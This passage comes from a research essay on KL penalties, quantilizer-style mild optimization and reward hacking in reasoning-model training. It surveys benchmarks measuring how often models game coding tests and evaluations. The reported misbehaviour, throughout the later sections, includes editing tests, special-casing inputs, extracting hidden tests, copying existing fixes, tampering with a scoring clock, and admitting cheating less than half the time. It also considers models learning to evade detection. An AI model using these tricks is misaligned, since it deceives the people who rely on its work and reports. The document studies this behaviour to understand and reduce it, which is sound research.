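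A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the actions, so doubling every reward changes nothing, whereas under a KL penalty it has the same effect as halving $\beta$. This matters in RLHF because a reward model's score usually has no fixed maximum. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta = 0.2$, an answer that the reward model mistakenly scores five standard deviations above the mean gets about 70 billion times the weight of an average answer. The penalty is therefore much weaker than a quantilizer against rare answers with extreme scores.

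### Where the penalty came from

The method comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system. In KL control, which researchers had worked out by 2007, an agent tries to maximize its reward while deviating as little as possible from a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) applied KL control to networks that generate sequences, using a network trained to imitate data as the prior policy.

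OpenAI then brought the KL constraint to language models trained on human preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles. They credited the constraint to *Sequence Tutor* and used it to keep the model's answers varied and to stop the policy from moving too far from text for which the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, they also used it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the people comparing continuations judged only style.

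Paul Christiano, a co-author, had debated task AGI with Yudkowsky, but none of the three reasons is about an AI that should do a limited job and stop. The second comes closest, since it treats the reward model as a proxy that will fail under strong optimization. Even in 2022, Korbak and colleagues wrote that the motivation for the penalty was "not widely understood", despite the popularity of RLHF.

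In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target divergence from the reference policy and let a controller adjust $\beta$ during training to meet it. The controller raised $\beta$ by up to 2% per update when the policy was too far from the reference policy and lowered it when the policy was too close. This gave them an adjustable setting for how far optimization could go, which is one of the things Yudkowsky had wanted, but the setting was loose. One set of runs with a smaller model had a target of 8 nats, the divergence of a quantilizer that picks from the top 1/3,000 of the reference policy's answers.

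A safety rationale for the KL penalty came later. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that KL penalties suit RLHF partly because people usually don't want the reward maximized without bound. It adds that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the KL divergence reaches a threshold.

### What happened to true reward as models moved away

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI provided evidence for that remark in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They measured how far a language model can be optimized against a reward model before the results get worse. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.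 They then optimized language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model. The gold model's score counts as the true reward here, although the gold model is itself only a model of human preferences.

As optimization went on, the proxy reward kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. The curves have a simple form in terms of $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$, the square root of the divergence from the starting policy:

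$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ measures how quickly true reward rises at first, and $b$ measures how strongly errors in the proxy reduce it. For best-of-n sampling, predicted true reward peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at four times the divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak.

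Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on samples of up to 1,000 answers, or about 6 nats of divergence, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher true reward. A larger language model didn't exploit the proxy more. True reward peaked at almost the same divergence with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same.

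Their result on the KL penalty is less encouraging for anyone who sees the penalty as a form of mild optimization. At a given divergence from the starting policy, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the true reward, which depended only on that divergence. So the penalty worked like early stopping, and training settled sooner, at a point that an unpenalized run would have passed through. They set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments. They also warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and that their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), already limits how much the policy changes in each update.

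The experiments also showed that KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization pressure between methods. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain in proxy reward. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting the reward, while others affect it a great deal and add little divergence. So in RLHF, how far training moved the policy mattered more than the KL penalty, and reasoning training ran for many more steps.

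### How outcome-based training works

A reasoning model writes out long reasoning before it answers. It learns to do so largely through outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards only the checked final result. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one of the first detailed accounts of this training, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The paper describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, and DeepSeek-R1. The reinforcement learning algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

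In each step of training, the current model writes a group of answers to the same question. For R1-Zero this was 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 in all. A program then checks them. It compares the result of a maths problem with a stored answer, or compiles code and runs it against test cases. A correct result earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, whatever the reasoning looked like. (A smaller matter is the format reward, which the model gets for marking off its reasoning from its answer.)

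Next, the algorithm compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with those of the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

This number is the answer's advantage. If 4 of 16 answers pass, each of them gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure gets −0.6. If only one passes, it gets 3.9, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. An update then makes the pieces of text (tokens) in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in the other answers less likely. The cycle repeats with a new set of questions.

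On the hard coding task, only about one group in 57 would contain a passing answer at the start. The pass would be due to tampering in roughly ten out of eleven such groups. The program can't distinguish tampering from a genuine pass, so the update would reinforce the tampering with an advantage of 3.9. Groups in which every answer fails have no effect, because all their advantages are zero.

GRPO does limit the size of each update. It compares a token's new probability with its probability under the model that wrote the answers, and once the ratio passes $1 + \varepsilon$, it stops rewarding any further increase. A common setting is $\varepsilon = 0.2$. But the limit resets with each new batch of answers, so a token with a probability of one in a thousand could become almost certain after 38 rounds of growth by a factor of 1.2. For the first stage of DeepSeek-R1's training, DeepSeek-AI set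 $\varepsilon$ to 10, which allows an elevenfold increase in a single round. This kind of limit keeps training stable but doesn't cap how much the model can change over many rounds.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A quantilizer selects only once, whereas each round of this training starts from the model the previous round produced, and only the KL penalty compares the model with an earlier version.

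### How the penalty shrank and then disappeared

DeepSeek-AI kept the penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001. In the RLHF objective with a pass-or-fail reward, this would cap the multiplier at $e^{1000}$, which is too high to have any practical effect. (The comparison is rough because GRPO rescales the rewards.) DeepSeek-AI also replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps, which divides R1-Zero's training into 26 periods. Even if the penalty had kept every answer from becoming more than twice as likely within a period, an answer could have become $2^{26}$, or about 67 million, times as likely over the whole run.

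In the usual PPO setup, the penalty for diverging from the reference policy applies to every token. Its total therefore grows with the answer's length, which the researchers argued may discourage the long reasoning that the training is meant to produce. GRPO instead adds the divergence to the training objective separately. A model can also move far from where it started over thousands of steps, so the researchers refreshed the reference policy to balance exploration against stability.

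Two months later, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University removed the term. *DAPO* (2025), their open training recipe, argues that RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the original, but a model that learns long reasoning can diverge significantly from its starting point, so the restriction "is not necessary". They also loosened the limit on each update, raising the upper $\varepsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.28, because the old limit made it hard for unlikely tokens to become more common. They discarded groups in which all answers were right or all were wrong, and kept sampling until the batch was full. On a task like the hard one above, this would leave mostly groups in which at least one answer had passed the tests without solving the task.

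*DAPO* reached 50% on AIME 2024 with an open model of 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek's method reached 47% with the same model and took twice as many training steps. The published breakdown attributes the improvement to changes in sampling, clipping, the treatment of overlong answers and the averaging of the loss. It doesn't measure the effect of removing the penalty, so the result doesn't show that the removal helped.

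Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a fuller argument for removing the penalty, based on the reward, in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*. They point out that in RLHF the penalty keeps the model close to the text on which the reward model is reliable. If a program can check the answer, they argue, there is no reward model to exploit, and the penalty only slows learning and uses memory for a second copy of the model. By 2026 removing the penalty had become a standard choice in research papers. For example, *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) includes the penalty in its objective and then sets $\beta = 0$, following *DAPO* and others.

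This argument holds for the data that *DAPO* used, because its 17,000 maths problems all have whole-number answers, which a program can compare without error. It is much weaker for code. DeepSeek's training data included about 8,000 bug-fixing problems from real software projects, where the reward came from unit tests, which a program can pass without fixing the bug. These tests are still a proxy, even though they weren't learned from human preferences. Developers had chosen checkable rewards because of reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks after seeing models exploit them in large-scale training. Switching to checkers removed one source of error, and developers then removed the penalty because of that switch, including on tasks where the checker has errors of its own.

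Other researchers kept the penalty, mostly because training worked better with it. In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours with a penalty coefficient of 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek's. Its researchers thought the case for removing the penalty applied mainly to models that had not yet learned to reason, and theirs already could. The penalty kept the answers varied and reduced overfitting to misleading rewards. After a while, though, it began to dominate the objective and learning slowed, so they reset the reference policy to a recent version of the model, particularly when test scores had stalled or fallen.

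Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *APO*, compared training with and without the penalty on a 3-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. Without the penalty, the model's reasoning improved faster and was better for most of the training, but then its reasoning scores began to fall. It also did worse on general tasks, which they attributed to forgetting. They proposed a penalty that weakens as a question gets harder. If 15 of 16 answers to a question are wrong, the one correct answer gets only about 16% of the normal penalty. This helps a model learn from a rare success, but it would also relax the restraint most on questions where a rare "success" is most likely to be a hack.

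The KL penalty can be essential for learning. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained small networks on sequence tasks and rewarded them only when the entire sequence was correct. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO raised the error rate from 14.5% to 66.6% for sequences of seven symbols, and from 27.6% to 92.5% for eight. These are toy problems, and *DAPO* shows that large language models can learn without the penalty, so whether it is needed evidently depends on the setting.

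The companies with the strongest models have published much less. *DAPO* says that OpenAI's account of its o1 model and DeepSeek's report both omit key details, and that other groups had struggled to reproduce DeepSeek's results. The evidence that the penalty declined therefore comes mainly from open recipes, and it doesn't show what the makers of closed models do.

### What the objective leaves open without a penalty

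With a pass-or-fail reward and no penalty, every policy that always passes gets the same expected reward, a case Dymetman (2026) analysed in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. A model that gives a single correct answer every time scores the same as one that gives all the correct answers in their original proportions. On the coding tasks, a policy that always tampers scores the same as one that always passes honestly. The objective doesn't determine which of these policies training produces, so the outcome depends on where the model starts and which passing answers it happens to find.

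In theory, a very small penalty would break the tie. Dymetman proved that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference policy restricted to passing answers, with their relative frequencies unchanged. On the hard task, that restricted policy tampers 91% of the time, the same rate as when designers keep only passing answers, so a tiny penalty does nothing to limit the tampering.

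Real networks may not even reach that policy, since they can't represent every distribution exactly. Dymetman illustrates the problem with five possible answers, three of them correct. One candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps the three correct answers close to their original proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. His figures imply that the second policy scores higher on the objective once $\beta$ falls below about 0.06. With a weak penalty, a small gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety, and training tends to concentrate the policy on a few passing answers. If one of those is a hack, the model may use it almost every time.

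### How far does reasoning training move a model?

DeepSeek-AI and *DAPO* both describe the drift from the starting model as significant. But some evidence suggests that reasoning training changes a model less than the rise in scores implies. Dymetman cites several studies, including one by Yue and colleagues from 2025, in which trained models did better than their base models with one attempt at each question but sometimes worse with many attempts, where a question counts as solved if any attempt is correct. In those cases the base model could find solutions that the trained model had lost, which suggests that training mostly concentrates probability on answers the base model already gave.

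Large gains in accuracy also don't require much divergence. To go from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, as R1-Zero did, a model has to diverge from its starting point by at least 0.96 nats per question on average, the same as a quantilizer that picks from the top 38% of answers. The real figure is bound to be higher, because training also changed R1-Zero's answers in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. For example, they became much longer and sometimes mixed languages.

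The rarer passing answers are under the reference policy, the further a model must move from that policy to produce only passing answers. If $p$ is the share of the reference policy's answers that pass, restricting it to those answers gives a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$ nats from the original. This is 2.3 nats on the easier coding task and 6.8 on the hard one. A model trained on questions it already gets right fairly often can therefore improve a lot while staying close to its reference policy.

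The finding that training brings out existing behaviour would be reassuring if nearly all of the reference policy's passing answers were honest. On the hard task, most of them are not, so a model that only concentrates on what it could already do ends up tampering. The finding therefore makes the reference policy more important, as it is for a quantilizer.

### Was mild optimization abandoned?

The published recipes give no sign that developers adopted mild optimization and then abandoned it. Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty to protect a reward model and keep text coherent, NVIDIA kept it for stability and variety, and *DAPO* dropped it as no longer necessary. None of them presented it as a form of mild optimization. The penalty that reasoning training dropped happened to work somewhat like a quantilizer, and Gao and colleagues had already found that it added little beyond early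 stopping.

Some current practices limit effort, though not to make optimization milder. To save computing costs, Zhao and colleagues give no reward to an answer that exceeds a fixed length, even if it is correct. In one small model, this cut the average answer from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy on five maths tests stayed at about 59–60%. Yudkowsky had wanted to limit the resources that a system puts into a decision, and a length limit does this crudely, but within the limit the model still learns to earn the reward as often as it can.

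When DeepSeek-AI trained R1 for general helpfulness, they used learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because they had found that longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking. This is early stopping, which Taylor and colleagues had classed as ad hoc mild optimization in 2016. DeepSeek-AI used the checkable rewards for maths and code for all 1,700 steps.

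## How often do reasoning models game the tests in coding tasks?

In evaluations since 2025, finished reasoning models have gamed coding tests between 0% and more than 90% of the time, depending on the model, the task and the instructions. A model may alter the tests, write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected results (special-casing), or find a stored answer and copy it. All of these are reward hacking, which most researchers who measure it call cheating.

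METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, drew attention to the problem in June 2025 with *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Models such as OpenAI's o3 had interfered with the clock that a scoring program relied on, a case that *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites. The behaviour was still common in early 2026. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by MIRI, reports METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark.

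### Tests that no honest program can pass

Because it is often hard to tell whether a program passed its tests honestly, Zhong and colleagues made honest passes impossible. They took existing coding tasks and changed the tests to contradict the task description. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong result, for example 3 where the correct count is 2. In the "conflicting" version, the original test stays and a second one expects a different result for the same input. Any program that passes must therefore depart from the description, so the pass rate measures how often models cheat.

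Each version included 349 tasks based on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects, and 103 based on LiveCodeBench, a set of short algorithmic problems. The models could read and edit the tests and had up to ten submissions. They were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off repair tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off algorithmic problems. On the conflicting repair tasks, o3 cheated 49% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 50%. Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models also special-cased inputs, wrote objects that compare equal to everything, and wrote code that returns different outputs for the same input on different calls.

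These tasks are an extreme case of the difficult coding task discussed earlier, in which tampered passes outnumbered honest ones by ten to one. Here there are no honest passes, so the benchmark measures what a model does when hacking is the only way to get the proxy reward, not how often that situation arises in ordinary work.

Surprisingly, models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model may need to understand a complicated project even to cheat on it. Rogero reports a seemingly opposite finding from another benchmark, where models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes hacked on harder variants. The two results are compatible, because making a solvable task harder lowers the chance of passing honestly and so makes hacking relatively more attractive, while an impossible task can't be passed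 honestly anyway, so making it harder only makes the hack harder to find.

In one variation directly relevant to mild optimization, Zhong and colleagues let the models end an attempt immediately by flagging the task for human attention. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting repair tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. So much of the two OpenAI models' cheating depended on having to keep submitting after each failure. The option reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks relatively little.

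Researchers have since used the same tasks on a much larger scale. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (November 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models, all working on problems with one wrong expected value. All instructions ended with a rule against altering or bypassing tests and against special-casing, so a model that cheated broke an explicit rule. The researchers varied the agents' surroundings, sometimes by planting teammates among them. The resulting cheating rates apply to particular social conditions and would be a poor estimate of how often a model cheats when it works alone.

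### Tasks with an answer left lying around

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, instead uses tasks that look solvable. It gave nine AI agents assignments in ten categories, from mathematical research to board games. Most assignments come with a clue that leads to an answer the agent shouldn't use, such as another candidate's submission. An agent counts as cheating if it tries to open the file the clue leads to, even if the attempt fails, but not if it only notices the clue. The instructions don't list what the agent must not do, but they usually imply that it should do its own work, for instance by describing the task as part of an interview.

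In the software category, the agent has to fix a bug in a project whose version history already contains the fix. The agent cheats if it looks for the fix there. Results in this category are largely unrelated to the overall scores.

| Agent | Cheating, average of all ten categories | Cheating, software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 10% |
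| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 0% |
| DeepSeek's model | 75% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% |

The average cheating rate across the nine agents is 57% overall but only 22% in software engineering. GPT-6 Sol never looked for the existing fix in the software engineering tasks, yet it cheated on every creative writing, computation and knowledge-work task. Developers may have worked hardest on preventing hacks in coding, where the problem first became notorious, and the improvement may not have carried over to other kinds of work. The temptation to look for an existing fix may also be familiar, since public benchmarks have had the same flaw. The results can't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that overall scores are a poor guide to how often a model games coding tests.

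Press coverage has caused some confusion about the numbers. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) gave a range from 48.2% for GPT-6 Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6, but the paper covers a partly different set of models. It includes Claude Opus 5.5, whose 11% is now the lowest score.

Phan and colleagues also found that agents cheated just as often in runs where they said they suspected someone was testing their honesty. In one run, Claude Opus 5 had seven protein designs rejected and then found a colleague's designs. It wrote that it shouldn't look at them but opened the file in its next step, so not knowing what the user wanted can't explain this case.

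Models also find opportunities to cheat that nobody planted. In June 2026, the coding company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. Rogero reports that 63% of the successful repairs came from retrieving a known solution. That is far above the software scores of most agents in CheatBench, but Cursor's figure covers only successful repairs and depends on the reviewing model's judgement of where each solution came from.

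The most recent figures come from a public tracker that Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The tracker has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and uses a broad definition of hacking. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. This has little to do with gaming a test, and Yudkowsky would have classed it as a failure to keep impact low.

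### How much depends on the instructions?

METR tried several wordings of the instructions in 2025, and Rogero reproduces the results. The rate of reward hacking was 80% both with the original instructions and with "Please do not cheat" added. It fell to 70% when METR asked the model not to reward hack, and also when METR told it that the work would support research on Alzheimer's disease. It rose to 95% when METR asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. All these figures are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 runs for each wording, so the differences could easily be due to chance. But none of the requests had a large effect.

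Zhong and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions had a large effect on cheating in their algorithmic problems. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting versions when the instructions only asked for a correct function and forbade changes to the tests, but on 1% under the strict instructions, which told it to stop if a test was flawed. For o3, the rate fell from more than 85% to 33%. The effect was much smaller on the repair tasks, where looser instructions raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

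The strict instructions forbade cheating and told the model to report the faulty test instead. METR's requests gave the model no alternative except to do the task honestly, which it may have been unable to do. This could explain part of the difference, though the models and tasks also differed.

Evidence from cybersecurity tasks falls between these results. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions and examined all 1,518 attempts. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0% of attempts to 8.5%. Four models cheated more under the warnings, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test equipment. In CheatBench, too, a reminder to do one's own work reduced cheating substantially for some agents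 but raised it for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, suggests in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that users can sometimes manage cheating with such instructions, because developers have made models follow instructions almost too closely.

A single rate of test gaming therefore means little unless we know what instructions the model was given. A low rate under strict instructions may show only that the model obeys a ban, not that it would respect the purpose of the task without one. Respecting the purpose matters more for mild optimization, because the designers of a task AGI can't list everything it must not do.

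### When cheating decides how capable a model looks

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The tests consist of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows.

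METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, the model's intermediate submissions carried code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depends almost entirely on how the cheated attempts count:

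- If they count as failures, which is METR's normal rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards them, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours.

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, depending on how cheated attempts are scored. Counting a cheated attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Discarding these attempts avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. Any figure far above a day is also an extrapolation beyond the tasks in the test.

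METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had to review and approve the post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Gaming the tests is an example of Goodhart's law in AI evaluation. The tests measured programming ability fairly well only while models mostly passed them by solving the tasks.

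### Why the rates are not comparable

The table shows how four of the studies differ. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one of them, and the Chinese-language news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives that study's figures by model.

| Study | Is an honest success possible? | Is there an explicit rule? | What counts as cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, conflicting repair tasks | No | Yes | Passing the tests | 54% for GPT-5 |
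| Phan and colleagues, software tasks | Yes | Usually implied | Looking for the existing fix | 0–68% by model |
| AISI, cybersecurity tasks | Yes | Yes, for some actions | Leaving the scope of the task or breaking a rule | 8–14% by model |
| Kouremetis, cybersecurity tasks, basic instructions | Yes | No | Any attempt, including failed ones | 33% across 22 models |

Phan and colleagues object that a model given contradictory tests may fix the test and disclose the change. ImpossibleBench counts this as cheating because the instructions forbid it, but a programmer who fixed an obviously wrong test and reported it would not be dishonest. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified code that matched a faulty test by citing compatibility with older versions of the software. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. ImpossibleBench's rates therefore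 measure exactly how often models pass the impossible tests, but only roughly how often they are dishonest.

CheatBench also has a weakness, which is that a model may not realize that the user expects unaided work. CheatBench adapted a chess task from another researcher that originally told agents to beat the best current chess algorithms. Cheating fell sharply when the prompt instead asked them to show their chess ability against other players. The original wording could reasonably have suggested that help from a chess program was allowed.

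*BAITBENCH* (2026) tries to reduce the reliance on such judgements. It gives machine-learning tasks an optional shortcut, a pattern that exists in the public data but not in a hidden set. A model that uses the shortcut scores well on the public data and worse on the hidden data, and the gap shows how much of its reported improvement was real. This comes close to directly comparing proxy reward with true reward. However, a model can also use such a pattern by mistake, so a large gap doesn't by itself show that the model exploited the shortcut deliberately.

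Reported cheating rates also depend on whether a study counts tasks or individual runs. CheatBench marks a software task as cheated if the model cheats in any recorded attempt at it, while Gray Swan and AISI report shares of individual runs. If a model cheated in 10% of attempts and had four attempts at each task, it would cheat on about 34% of tasks.

Audits of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, show how much these choices can change a result. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs, another audit found it in 3.4% of successful attempts (16 out of 464), and Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of successful attempts. The paper behind his post, also called *Every Model Cheats* (2026), covers more models than the 3.4% audit. It also counts failed attempts to cheat, probing of the test equipment, and web searches that name the challenge, while the earlier audit counted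 only confirmed downloads of published solutions. Better detection may account for part of the difference, but measuring its effect would require applying both sets of rules to the same logs.

Reported cheating rates also depend on how much of the cheating is detected. When Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to review attempts known to be cheating, the reviewers caught 86–89% on the algorithmic problems but only 42–65% on the repair tasks. If a model cheats in half of its attempts and a reviewer catches half of those, the published rate is 25%. Asking the model whether it cheated doesn't reliably fill the gap. In AISI's tests, models admitted what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

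### Are newer models worse?

A fair comparison requires testing several models on the same tasks, and such comparisons have produced conflicting results. In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more. Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, cheated less than current models on matched tasks, even when the older models had found an opportunity to cheat. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol also suggests that cheating has increased.

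But Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated less in ImpossibleBench than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. In CheatBench, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11% and the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46%. Rogero cites another benchmark, SpecBench, in which more capable models hacked less. AISI ran five models 475 times each and found no link between capability and cheating. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, and differences that small could be due to chance. Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had seen in a public model, but in AISI's tests it cheated less often than GPT-5.4.

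The clearest pattern is that companies differ and that a new model can game tests much less often than its predecessor. AISI attributes the behaviour more to how developers train and align a model than to its ability. Developers also publish their own measurements in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, but outsiders can't always check them. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.1 included a set of impossible tasks, but Zhong and colleagues note that it did not disclose how the company had built or scored them.

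A benchmark that only counts detected hacks can't distinguish a model that has stopped cheating from one that has become better at hiding it. METR considered Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that training had taught it to avoid detection. ImpossibleBench is less vulnerable to this problem, because a pass reveals the hack however well the model disguises it.

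### Reasoning models and their predecessors

Few benchmarks have tested reasoning models alongside models without reasoning training. ImpossibleBench included GPT-4.1, a conventional chat model that OpenAI released in the same month as o3. Zhong and colleagues found only 13 cheating attempts by GPT-4.1 on the conflicting repair tasks, across two versions of the agent software. If it ran each of the 349 tasks once per version, its rate was about 2%, compared with 49% for o3 and 54% for GPT-5 with the fuller version of the software. This is the most striking evidence from finished models that reasoning training increases hacking. But GPT-4.1 was also a weaker programmer, and a model needs some skill to pass a contradictory test even by cheating.

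The evidence outside coding is less clear. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) compared two versions of the Qwen3 model, one that reasons at length and one that doesn't. They tested both in small grid worlds where the visible reward differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. In a boat race, where an agent can collect points by moving back and forth over one tile, the reasoning version completed laps and got a hidden score of 48, while the other got −9. In a task about watering tomatoes, the reasoning version's visible reward was about twice its hidden score (7.8 against 3.8), while the other version's were equal. The instructions did not mention the goal of either task, so some of these differences may reflect how well each version guessed it.

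These comparisons can't establish what causes hacking. GPT-4.1 and o3 received different amounts of reinforcement learning, but they presumably also differ in their training tasks, the quality of the checkers and any later training against cheating. If a company doubled its reinforcement learning and fixed its faulty tests at the same time, its next model might hack less. The benchmarks also don't record whether a developer used a KL penalty, so they can't show whether dropping it made hacking more common. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller open models themselves because it is impossible to isolate the effect of optimizing a reward in frontier models, whose makers use proprietary methods that usually include reinforcement learning on code and mathematics.

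## Does more reinforcement learning cause more reward hacking?

One comparison of finished models comes close to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested two DeepSeek models that share a base model and pretraining data. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly by imitating example answers after pretraining, hacked in 0.4–0.8% of cases. R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning alone after pretraining, hacked in 12–16%. The paper calls this strong evidence of an association but not a clean test, because everything after pretraining differed between the two models. Training experiments, which can change one thing at a time, support a qualified yes. Once a model has found a hack that earns reward more reliably than honest work, further training makes the hack more common. But several models have trained for hundreds of steps with a loophole available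 and never used it. Few studies have varied optimization pressure itself, measured in training steps, attempts per task or learning rate (the size of each update). Most have varied the loophole, the earlier training data or the instructions.

### Hacks in the earlier training data

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task whose true reward is easy to compute. The model gets a few numbers and a target, and must reach the target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it. It can pass by solving the puzzle, by changing the target to a number it can reach, or by rewriting the test so that everything passes. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and a separate reward is given for correct formatting. The true reward is 1 if the solution solves the original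 puzzle, and training never uses it.

They trained eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on this task for a few hundred steps of GRPO. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles, although they could have used the same loophole.

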